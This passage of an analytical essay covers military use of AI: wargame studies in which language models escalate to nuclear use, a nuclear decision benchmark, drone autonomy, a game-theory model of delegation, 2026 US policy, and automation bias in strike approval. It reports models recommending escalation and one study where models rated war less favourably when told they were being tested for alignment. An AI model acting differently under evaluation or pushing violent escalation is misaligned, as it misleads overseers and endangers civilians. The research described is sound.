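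This is evidence that advice can continue to influence people after it is found to be wrong, which is similar to automation bias. It is weaker evidence about goals, because Donovan's mistake was about the means.

Another trial, on 1 July 2025, came closer to goal setting. Army strategists on their basic course also used AI assistance, this time to propose US policy after a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the AI's first recommendation, so they didn't simply adopt its aims. But the facilitator noticed that the students had left Taiwan out of their proposals. The AI's advice never mentioned Taiwan either, and that omission may have shaped the policy.

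Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot make the kind of inference a commander needs when a situation has no precedent. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one exercise with a model that is now old, especially since the students missed Taiwan too. They admit that their evidence is anecdotal, and they don't report measuring what the participants wanted before seeing the advice. Still, their recommendation that people think about a problem before consulting the machine is sensible, because a commander who has already written down an acceptable level of harm can at least see later if that level has changed.

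### Language models as leaders in wargames

If a machine's advice can influence a commander's aims, it matters which aims the machine tends to favour. Researchers have studied this mostly through simulations in which language models act as national leaders and make the decisions themselves.

Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, by having eight copies of the same model each run an invented country for 14 simulated days. Each country had its own history and objectives, and could choose from 27 actions that ranged from peaceful ones, such as trade negotiations, to a nuclear strike. Each game started from either a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. Elbaum and Panter (2025) report in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that Rivera and colleagues ran each simulation ten times, which would make 150 games.

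All five models escalated in some form, often suddenly, and sometimes even in the neutral scenario. They tended to get into arms races, and in rare cases they launched nuclear weapons. The models weren't told that this was a simulation. But no humans played the same game for comparison, and some of the invented countries had instructions to change the world order, which probably encouraged escalation. Rivera and colleagues also warn that their prompts probably affected the results.

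*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared national security experts with teams simulated by models in a two-move wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. The simulated teams' aggressiveness depended on whether the model wrote out a discussion between the players or simply stated their decision, so a staff officer who changed the format of a request might change the advice without meaning to. The models also failed to reflect differences in the players' backgrounds and preferences.

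These models are now several generations old. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which are newer but also have successors. The models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union in the early Cold War. Each model played each rival six times and itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

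Models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. In 76 percent, they escalated at least to threatening strategic nuclear strikes. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. The table shows how often each model reached each level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Strategic nuclear threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
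|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of its games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column counts accidents as well as deliberate choices. Under the rules, any nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident that raised it by one to three steps. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars were accidents, after it had chosen something less extreme. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, once. The other columns may include accidents too.

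Payne's rules also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two sides' actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that made concessions would usually have lost ground, so the lack of concessions is less surprising than it sounds. The briefings encouraged escalation too, by describing one leader as unpredictable and, in some scenarios, warning that the opportunity might not come again.

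GPT-5.2's results are the most interesting for goal setting. The game didn't specify the models' ultimate objective. In one game without a deadline, GPT-5.2 described its objective as regaining territory "while avoiding a spiral into actual nuclear employment". Payne takes such statements as a sign that GPT-5.2 put avoiding escalation above winning. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons only 17 percent of the time and lost every game against the other models. In one such game, it played itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, such as alerts and posturing, even though one side was slowly losing territory.

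In games with a deadline, GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold every time and won 75 percent of its games against the other models. Payne suggests that its safety training set a high threshold for escalation but not an absolute limit, though he can't prove this without details of how OpenAI trained it. He also can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario, and 21 games is a small sample. Still, the strait operation has a 72-hour deadline, and a staff that had tested a model only in crises without deadlines would have little idea what it might advise in hour 70.

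### One question at a time

A larger and more recent test gives a calmer picture. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts. In 76 of them, a nuclear-armed state had to decide how far to escalate. The others concerned acquiring nuclear weapons, stopping other states from acquiring them, and arms control. For each scenario, the models recommended one of a fixed set of options. Jensen and colleagues varied the state and the wording and asked every version five times, producing about 380,000 answers.

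Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers about escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. They chose to threaten nuclear force in 8 to 22 percent of answers, depending on the model. They almost unanimously advised states against acquiring nuclear weapons.

Payne's 95 percent is a share of games, while the rate below 2 percent from Jensen and colleagues is a share of answers, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions, counting both players. If models independently chose nuclear use in 2 percent of decisions, about 47 percent of such games would include it at least once. The rest of the gap could come from the different models, Payne's rules, or players reacting to each other's moves. A model that looks safe when it answers one question might therefore be less safe over a three-day operation in which staff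 consult it every hour.

The benchmark's results on consistency are more worrying than its averages. All five answers to the same question about escalation agreed only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of these questions, the same model recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in some of its answers but not in others. Two commanders who asked the same question a minute apart might get different advice, one to threaten nuclear force and the other to wait. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava et al., 2024) had already reported inconsistent advice from all five models tested, even though the models could answer in their own words.

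The models' advice also varied by state. They chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea but about 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues avoid calling this bias, because states have different doctrines and some openly threaten early nuclear use.

The models also don't fit on a single scale from hawkish to dovish. Gemini avoided escalation more often than any other model, but it declined to cooperate on arms control 69 percent of the time. Some of those refusals may be due to the multiple-choice format. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, 14 of 24 answers about arms control were "None of the above," and all 14 proposed cooperating under certain conditions.

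Other experiments have changed models' choices without changing the crisis. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, put nine models in the last round of a game in which only their own side had nuclear weapons and retaliation was impossible. Only the language varied. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) describes a simulated dispute over sovereignty in Greenland. Priming eight models for coercion made all of them escalate more, while a framing that emphasised norms greatly reduced escalation.

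The models in these experiments received no new information about what was at stake. If changing the language or framing of a prompt can change whether a model recommends a nuclear strike, the model probably has no settled view, hawkish or peaceful. The person who writes the prompt may then influence the operation's aims without realising it.

### Whether the games predict real advice

There is good reason to doubt that simulated play predicts the advice models would give in a real crisis. The models in these games chose actions themselves, whereas an adviser would have to convince a person who may know the opponent and fear the consequences. The games also have fixed options and artificial rewards, and they may remove safeguards. A real commander might have met a refusal, since Touchent found that several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, though all nine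 took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game.

Elbaum and Panter, of the Council on Foreign Relations, think it is premature to restrict the use of language models in national security. They repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran each version ten times. Instructing the model to write down its thoughts about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear actions. Reducing the randomness of its answers almost to zero cut the score by 48 percent.

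These simple changes had large effects, which show that people can put an aim back into a system that was ignoring it. But Elbaum and Panter tested only one model, and their scoring didn't measure whether the countries achieved their objectives, so a country that gave up its coast without a fight could have scored very well. The staff would also have to think of the instruction, and it wouldn't have helped with the neighbour's airspace, which nobody could type into the system.

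A test can also make a model look more restrained than it would be in use. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 current models to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they would be to start a full-scale war. The prompts covered all 32 combinations of high or low chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. Each model answered each prompt ten times as written and ten times with "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start, giving 12,800 answers. The added sentence lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model became less willing.

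The sentence also changed which factors influenced the models most. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, while civilian deaths had the largest influence on 12 with it. This was mainly because success and domestic support had less influence, and Chupilkin found no clear general increase in concern for civilians. The sentence was unusually blunt, and he doesn't claim that the models were deceiving anyone. But an armed force could choose a model because civilian deaths influenced it most in a safety test, then find that the chance of success influenced it most when it was used for planning.

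So the gap between tests and real use could make models look either more dangerous or safer than they are. Better games between machines won't settle which, because they leave out the person receiving the advice. Jensen and colleagues recommend studying whether models' tendencies change decisions when people and machines work together. Researchers could present two groups of officers with the same crisis and give only one group a model's recommendations. They could ask every officer, at the start and again at the end, what the operation should achieve and how many civilian deaths it would justify.

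## How the transfer of functions could grow

Armed forces are unlikely to wait for such experiments before handing more work to machines. They have mostly delegated one function at a time, because people were too slow, out of contact or too few to do the job. People who stop doing a job get worse at it, which makes the function harder to take back.

### Twenty seconds

If a ship's radar detects a missile 20 km away, approaching at 1 km per second, the crew has 20 seconds to notice it, rule out a friendly aircraft, choose a weapon and open fire. The Phalanx gun, a ship's last line of defence, has even less time. Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* puts its range at only a couple of miles, which such a missile crosses in about three seconds.

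This is why navies automated ship defence so early. The US Navy tested Phalanx aboard the USS Bigelow in 1977, and production began the next year, according to GulfLINK, a US military website. The gun handles the whole engagement, from search to ceasing fire, which usually takes several separate systems. Kunstmann (2025), in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, explains that the Navy needs automated responses faster than human reactions. Air defence on land has the same need.

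The captain who switches Phalanx to automatic gives up the decision to fire but still chooses the goal of destroying whatever is about to hit the ship. That instruction covers nearly every case, because almost nothing harmless flies at a warship that fast. By contrast, a launcher inside the port town may drive away within minutes, but the commander isn't forced to decide in 20 seconds how many civilians a strike on it may kill.

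For plans and aims, the time pressure comes from the opponent. If the opponent's staff used software to revise its plan every ten minutes while the force in the strait took three hours, the opponent could change its plan 18 times before the force had answered the first one. A commander might accept that disadvantage for a decision that could widen the war, but a crew can't accept even a 20-second delay in interception. Speed is therefore a much better reason to delegate interception than aims.

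### Drones that lose contact

In Ukraine, delegation to machines has spread more because of jamming than because of the need for speed. The pilot of a small attack drone usually steers it by radio, using its camera feed. A jammer blocks the signal with noise, and the attack fails unless the drone can guide itself. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot called Mex recalls a 20-kilometre strike on what appeared to be a Russian tank and says the unit could not have hit it without the additional guidance.

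Ukrainian officials told Euromaidan Press (2026) that the newer long-range drones navigate without satellite signals by comparing the roads and rivers below with stored satellite images. Near the target, the drones switch from manual guidance to autonomous control, and software searches the video for military equipment. Ukrainian firms also sell such functions as separate software that fits many kinds of drone, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. An army can therefore add autonomy to drones it already owns.

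The functions have spread quickly from one class of drone to the next. Trench Art, a publication about the war, reports that short-range drones received AI targeting on a large scale from 2025 and mid-range ones in 2026. The longer a drone's range, the longer it may have to fly without its pilot. A drone flying at 100 km/h that loses its link 500 metres from a tank flies alone for 18 seconds, and the pilot has probably already seen everything relevant. If it loses the link 50 km away, it flies alone for half an hour, and in that time the tank may leave and a bus may stop in its place.

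If the pilot picked the tank before losing contact, the machine is carrying out a human decision. If the link fails before the pilot has found anything, the machine must either give up or choose a target itself. Engineers could program it to do either, so jamming alone doesn't determine how much a force delegates. Some Ukrainian units keep the pilot in control by guiding drones through fibre-optic cable, which the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) lists among the protections against jamming. But the cable can't be very long, and each drone still needs its own pilot.

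### More machines than operators

In June 2017, a Chinese state-owned company flew a then-record swarm of 119 drones that coordinated with one another. Elsa Kania, an American analyst of the Chinese military, mentions the flight in a commentary reprinted as Al Majalla's *Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Power*, and suggests that China could use swarms as a cheap way to attack American aircraft carriers. Flying that swarm by hand would have taken 119 pilots, and a factory can double its output of drones much faster than an air force can train twice as many pilots.

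The United States now wants large numbers too. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth calls for "both quality and quantity" in Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026), meaning expensive weapons alongside many cheap autonomous ones. The Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in fiscal year 2027, up from $226 million the year before, according to The National's *Pentagon to form new autonomous warfare command for drones* (2026). The number of drones won't grow by the same factor of about 240, because the group is also taking over work that other offices used to fund.

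The operator of a drone swarm assigns tasks to the whole group instead of directing each drone and each attack. In the strait, the operator might tell sixty drones to find the launchers along a stretch of coast, and software would divide up the search and decide which drone attacks which launcher. People would still set the goals, but one short instruction would have to cover everything that sixty pilots might have noticed and judged for themselves.

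### Skills that fade

The US Naval Academy stopped teaching midshipmen to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellite navigation seemed to have made it unnecessary. It brought the subject back in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable or hack the satellites. The Navy could revive the subject because the method was in textbooks and some people still knew it, but the judgement of an experienced targeting officer is harder to write down.

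Staff turnover speeds up the loss. If a headquarters replaces a third of its planners every year, three years after the software takes over, nobody will have planned an operation there without it. The commander could still order the staff to switch the software off, but they would produce worse plans than their predecessors did. Any comparison between the staff and the software would favour the software, even if it had not improved.

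Annett and Giordano describe a related change in their April 2026 essay *Losing the Loop*. As software takes over filtering and ranking information, the person shifts from making decisions to supervising and becomes less inclined to question the software's output. They call these effects measurable but report no measurements, so the essay is little more than a plausible warning. Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* argues that armed forces should preserve human skills and tools in case an enemy hacks the AI, and admits that this would be costly and might look Luddite.

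### Early predictions

People have long expected machines to displace humans from military decisions. *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* (Adams 2001), published in the US Army War College's journal, argued that future weapons would be too fast, too small and too numerous for people to direct, and would produce more data than people could handle. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania 2017), a study of Chinese military writing, reported that some thinkers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) similarly expected a "singularity" on the battlefield, a point after which human thought could no longer keep up with the speed of combat.

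In *Battlefield Singularity*, Kania (2017) attributed the idea only to "certain PLA thinkers". She found no official PLA strategy for AI and noted that the PLA also valued cooperation between people and machines, but she thought the PLA might be less reluctant than the US military to take humans out of the loop. Western writers call such a war "hyperwar", and *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* discusses how human decisions might almost disappear from its cycle of observing, deciding and acting.

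Herr (2015) gave reason for doubt in *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?*, pointing out that analysts had already predicted in the 1960s that human performance would matter much less in combat. The US Navy neglected dogfighting in that decade because it expected missiles to decide air battles at long range. After disappointing results over Vietnam, it opened the Topgun school in 1969 to teach its pilots to dogfight again.

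Adams was largely right about the pressures. Drones in Ukraine are small and numerous, and *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) cites reports that AI-enabled target selection helped the United States hit an unprecedented number of targets quickly in its 2026 air strikes on Iran. But human decision-making has declined much less than he expected. People still decide what the drones in Ukraine are there to do. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard describes the existing technology as "task-level autonomy", such as automatic tracking and guidance on the final approach.

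The singularity has not arrived either, and no government is publicly known to let a machine choose its war aims. Kania's guess about which country would be less reluctant is harder to assess. The most explicit official text about giving machines the initiative is now American, but the PLA publishes so little that a Chinese equivalent could exist without outsiders knowing.

### A model of the competition

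A simple game shows why two states might both delegate decisions to AI even if each would prefer that neither did. Each state chooses whether to require human approval for a certain kind of action, such as a strike on a mobile launcher. If both require it, each gets 3 points. If only one delegates, it acts faster and gets 4, while the other gets 1. If both delegate, neither gains an advantage, and each gets 2 because it faces a faster and less predictable opponent.

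Machines also make mistakes, so any side that delegates loses d points, the expected cost of its errors. The table gives one side's result.

| | The rival keeps approval | The rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| This side keeps approval | 3 | 1 |
| This side delegates | 4 − d | 2 − d |

If the rival keeps approval, delegating is better when 4 − d is more than 3, that is, when d is below 1. If the rival delegates, delegating is better when 2 − d is more than 1, which is the same condition. So whatever its rival does, a side does better to delegate if d is below 1 and to keep approval if d is above 1.

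The results are worst when errors do almost enough harm to deter delegation. At d = 0.9, both sides delegate and each gets 1.1 points. If errors were slightly more harmful, at d = 1.1, both sides would keep approval and each would get 3.

The value of d depends on how reliable the machine is and where a force uses it. If a serious mistake subtracts 20 points and happens in 2 percent of operations, d is 0.4, and both sides delegate. That might describe missile defence on the open sea. If the same mistake happens in 10 percent of operations, perhaps because the launchers are parked among civilian trucks, d is 2, and both sides keep human approval. With these numbers, the choice changes at an error rate of 5 percent. The model therefore predicts that armed forces will delegate some functions and keep others, which is roughly what they have done.

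But a government may not count all the harm that errors cause. If the errors in the strait do 1.6 points of harm, but the government ignores half of that because it falls on foreigners, the government will act as if d were 0.8 and delegate. Laws, courts and newspapers can raise d by holding leaders accountable for harm to other people. Officials can also misjudge d, especially if they deploy a system before testing it thoroughly.

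Human approval also becomes less valuable as reviewers lose their skills. If lack of practice lowers its value by half a point, the results in the top row fall to 2.5 and 0.5, and delegation becomes the better choice whenever d is below 1.5. A state with d at 1.2 would have kept human approval at first but would now give it up, even though its machines have not become more reliable.

The model covers only one round, but rivals face each other for decades. Suppose d is 0.5 and each state would respond to the other's delegation by delegating permanently. A state that delegates first gets 3.5 points instead of 3 in that round, then 1.5 instead of 3 in every later round. Restraint would be the better choice for any government that cared much about the future. That government would also need a way to detect delegation by its rival, which is difficult because a drone that waits for approval looks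 the same from outside as one that doesn't.

The model also assumes that errors harm only the side that delegates, but if a machine sank a ferry and started a war, both sides would suffer. The side that delegated would have no reason to count its rival's losses, so the model understates the harm that competition can do. It also treats the two states as identical. A country with few soldiers and an invader on its territory gains more than 1 point from delegation and will tolerate more errors.

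For goal setting, the most doubtful assumption is that delegation always brings an advantage. Faster interception helps, but a government that let software revise its war aims every ten minutes might confuse its allies and troops as much as the enemy, and would gain little from being first. Competition therefore gives states a strong reason to delegate interception and a much weaker one to delegate aims. The danger is that they delegate aims unintentionally, as part of a planning system they bought for its speed.

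### American steps in 2026

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. He called military AI a race in which "speed wins", and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He didn't define alignment, which in AI research means getting a system to pursue what people intend. In the model's terms, he was claiming that d is small compared with the advantage of speed, but the memo contains no estimate of either.

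The strategy launched seven projects. One, Agent Network, develops AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it). That range could include work in which staffs now set intermediate goals. Hegseth also wanted new commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Project leaders must report monthly on how fast they deploy systems, but the unclassified memo requires no comparable measure of errors or civilian harm. Officials may therefore learn much more about the benefits of delegation than about its drawbacks.

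In April, the Joint Staff approved a new edition of the targeting doctrine whose 2018 version describes the six-phase cycle. The new edition isn't public, but Bloomberg News saw it and described it in a June article, which NDTV republished. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating actions, and envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems". The reasoning is the same as in the model, where each side delegates because it expects the other side to gain an advantage if it doesn't.

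The change from approving strikes to monitoring them matters because a strike then goes ahead if the person is busy and does nothing, whereas before it would not have. A system that "initiates" an action could take over even more, since it may also have decided that the action was worth taking.

The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight. It says AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply any. Commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing. The chapter describes a possible future and doesn't authorise any particular weapon. The Pentagon's separate directive on autonomous weapons still applied, and a presidential memorandum in June gave officials 90 days to update that policy.

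A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets. This is compatible with the doctrine, because the official was describing the present and the chapter is about the future. But the scope of the promise depends on which decisions count as critical. The official's statement is also hard to reconcile with Phalanx, unless the official meant to exclude older automation or defensive fire. On the day the article appeared, the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents for commanders, and its chief digital and AI officer said that human judgment would stay at the centre of every targeting decision.

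Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, in a speech at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a four-star officer will lead it and that it will have some of the powers of a military service, so that it can buy and field autonomous systems quickly. The Pentagon aims to establish the command by 1 October 2027 and needs legislation from Congress. Until then, a team called Project Agincourt is preparing for the launch. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also set up its own component command.

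A Pentagon memo of 30 November set the next deadlines for the Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) lists 4 December for guidance to the joint force and instructions to the services on careers in robotics, 31 December for talks with Congress about the command's powers, and 7 January 2027 for nominating its commander. According to the memo, if Congress doesn't pass the legislation, the defense secretary can delegate the powers he already has.

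The new command's purpose is to provide more machines and adapt them faster, so it mainly adds to the pressure of numbers. Nothing in these announcements authorizes its machines to choose targets or aims. Hegseth also wants to test autonomous systems in realistic exercises and, where possible, in combat. These tests would give engineers better information about errors than a test range can, but some of the errors would harm civilians and soldiers.

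### What holds delegation back

The simplest obstacle is that the machines are unreliable. Bohdan, a Ukrainian drone pilot whose unit had tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "raw, unfinished tech" and handled moving targets badly, such as a vehicle on uneven ground. He expected more use of fibre-optic drones instead. Soldiers have a strong interest in rejecting a weapon that misses. But Mex's account shows that other pilots already depend on such guidance, and engineers have good reason to fix the faults that pilots complain about. Engineers are less likely to hear about a planning program that leaves out a goal, because the omission doesn't cause a visible miss.

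Allies can also slow the transfer. In coalition air campaigns, each country usually appoints an officer, known as a red card holder, who can keep its forces out of a strike that its own rules forbid. If an ally lent the force in the strait an airfield on condition that a person approved every strike near the port town, the force could lose the airfield by delegating those strikes, which adds to d. Allies can also speed up the transfer, because an ally that shares the force's software may have to accept the software's speed or let others fight without it.

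Public opinion is a weaker obstacle than campaigners might hope. In January 2026, Jungherr and colleagues had the polling company Ipsos survey 9,000 people, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to running a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

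The fully autonomous lethal system got the least support in every country, but its average rating was below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. (The paper once gives the midpoint as 3.5, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4.) The question described a defensive system, and Jungherr and colleagues expect people who object to lethal autonomy on principle to object more strongly to an offensive one.

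People who saw more benefits in AI in general were much more supportive of its military uses, and hawkish people were somewhat more supportive. More surprisingly, people who saw greater risks in AI were also slightly more supportive. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some respondents may fear the technology and therefore not want their country to be without it. The two states in the model reason the same way. Jungherr and colleagues also suggest that people who rate AI as risky may simply consider it important. The survey can't show which explanation is right.

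None of the survey's six questions asked whether a machine should choose an operation's goal. The closest question described AI that suggests options for attack during combat, and people accepted that more readily than the fully autonomous system. Voters may therefore resist a machine that fires by itself while paying little attention to one that decides which plans a commander sees. The survey also left out Ukraine, where people have the most pressing reasons to accept delegation to machines.

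### Signs that delegation is reaching goals

Delegating more to machines doesn't necessarily mean that they are choosing goals. A navy could automate every gun and still decide what the guns should defend. The table lists differences between the two that an inspector, a legislator or a well-placed officer could look for.

| What to look at | Machines carry out tasks | Machines are starting to choose goals |
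|---|---|---|
| The orders people give them | Search this beach for launchers until 6 a.m. | Keep the strait open |
| Who starts an action | A person requests a plan or a strike | Software starts operations that nobody requested |
| Limits on harm | Only a named commander can change them | Software adjusts them as the battle changes |
| Lost contact | The machine finishes the approved attack or returns | The machine chooses a new target or mission |
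| Judging success | People decide whether the goal has been met | Software declares success and moves to the next objective |
| Staff work | Officers still write aims and draft some plans | The posts and courses for doing so disappear |

A broad order doesn't by itself transfer goal setting to a machine, because commanders give human subordinates broad orders too. The transfer happens when the machine also decides what the order leaves open and nobody reviews the result. The other signs are stronger evidence of a transfer, especially software that adjusts the limits on harm, because those limits are part of the goal.

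By the end of 2026, most public evidence from the United States concerned intentions. Agent Network's scope includes campaign planning, and the targeting doctrine describes future AI that initiates actions, but neither shows that software has set an objective in a real operation. Ukrainian drones that finish an attack after losing contact belong in the middle column if a pilot chose the target.

Outsiders can't see most of these signs. The limits on harm are settings in classified software, and even the targeting doctrine stayed out of the news for about two months after its approval. Staff posts and training courses are easier to track because armed forces have to recruit and pay for them. If an army closed its course for operational planners while buying planning agents, that would be a better warning than another drone swarm demonstration.

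## What happens when a person must approve each strike

Officials usually answer fears that machines are taking over by promising that a person will approve every strike. Armed forces can easily meet this promise formally, because engineers can build software that sends no order until somebody clicks "approve". Whether the reviewer has any control over the strike depends on what they see and can check, how long the check takes, and what happens to them if they refuse.

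### Inside the approval step

In the strait, a reviewer at headquarters might receive a drone picture of a long vehicle under netting, labelled "launcher", with a confidence score of 91 percent, a recommended missile and an estimate of two civilian deaths. The screen doesn't show the options that software filtered out earlier, and probably doesn't show where the 91 percent came from. According to an article on the law site Just Security, this opacity can make it hard for operators to tell when a system's output is unreliable.

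The Pentagon uses the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, for this kind of work. In March 2026, Palantir posted a video of Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrating it. According to ABC 17 News, he showed how Maven can identify possible targets and move them into a "workflow" for military leaders to consider, and said this had previously taken eight or nine systems. Using one system saves a lot of time, but an analyst who had to look up the same site in several systems had several chances to notice that they disagreed.

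The software chose that vehicle because it looked like a launcher in the drone picture, so the vehicle will probably look like one to the reviewer too, even on a closer look. An independent check needs information the software didn't use, such as video from another angle, a recent satellite image or a call to somebody who knows the port. Each can take minutes.

Rejecting a strike can also do harm. Suppose that 10 of every 100 nominations are wrong, and that 6 of the wrong ones and 9 of the correct ones look odd. A reviewer who rejects all 15 odd cases prevents 6 bad strikes but spares 9 real targets, so most of the rejections are mistakes. Superiors are also more likely to hear about a wrong rejection than a wrong approval. A launcher that the reviewer spared may sink a ship that night, while a burnt-out lorry can look like a burnt-out launcher in a photograph, so a wrong approval may never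 be discovered. Even an honest reviewer could therefore learn to approve strikes when in doubt.

### Ten reviewers, ten thousand nominations

A larger war could overload a headquarters, though ten launchers wouldn't. In The Innovator's *Focus On AI*, the retired US admiral Mark Montgomery says the military is processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day and striking most of them.

Suppose ten reviewers each have eight usable hours a day, or 4,800 minutes in total. They can spend 4.8 minutes on each nomination if there are 1,000 a day, but only 29 seconds if there are 10,000. Assume that 10 percent of nominations are wrong at either volume, and that reviewers catch 60 percent of the errors at the slower pace but only 10 percent at the faster one. For simplicity, also assume that they never reject a correct nomination.

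| | 1,000 nominations a day | 10,000 nominations a day |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each | 4.8 minutes | 29 seconds |
| Wrong nominations | 100 | 1,000 |
| Errors the reviewers catch | 60 | 100 |
| Wrong approvals | 40 | 900 |
| Wrong approvals as a share of all approvals | 4.3% | 9.1% |

When the volume grows tenfold, wrong approvals grow more than twentyfold, from 40 to 900 a day, because the reviewers also miss a larger share of the errors. At that pace, they prevent only 100 of the 1,000 wrong strikes that would happen without them. Ninety more reviewers would restore the 4.8 minutes per nomination, but the larger team would still approve 400 wrong strikes a day. To keep the number at 40 with the original ten reviewers, the software would have to be wrong only about once in 225 nominations instead of once in ten. At that volume, civilians' safety depends much more on the software's accuracy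 than on the people checking it.

These rates are assumptions. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven identifies objects correctly roughly 60 percent of the time, but this doesn't show how many nominations are wrong, because a mislabeled object doesn't necessarily become a nomination. Experiments are needed to measure how many errors reviewers catch.

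### Experiments on people who check machines

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, gave an early warning about automation bias in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004). She described the bias as ignoring or failing to look for contrary information once a computer has supplied an answer. She advised against high levels of automation where time is short, conditions keep changing and the computer can be wrong. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), she wrote that decision support systems are also vulnerable to problems of accountability.

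A laboratory experiment had already measured the effect. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task with reliable gauges that showed the information they needed. Some students also had a computer that was usually right about when to act. When the computer missed an event, its users responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without a computer. When it gave wrong advice, most users followed it, even though the gauges contradicted it.

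Newer experiments use military tasks. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the US Military Academy with the general public. After five practice rounds, each participant has 7 or 10 seconds to classify each of ten aircraft, whose features are partly or fully obscured. Participants receive advice and are told whether it comes from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and how much testing or training the adviser has had. This design can separate trust in AI from trust in any adviser. But half of the eight kinds of advice are wrong, far more than an army would accept from a real system, and people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare.

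In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task to study how knowledge of AI affects such decisions. People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust the algorithm. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little, then levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and the adviser's described competence also affected the results. If training works in the same way, a short course on AI could make reviewers worse before it makes them better, although the experiment compared people with different levels of knowledge and didn't train anyone.

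The most worrying result is in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman et al., 2024). Participants saw brief images, had to tell enemy combatants from civilians, and decided whether to kill them. An AI adviser then disagreed with some of their decisions at random. Participants reversed most of those decisions, and their accuracy fell. They couldn't look at the image again before making their final decision, so they had only a fading memory of it to weigh against the advice.

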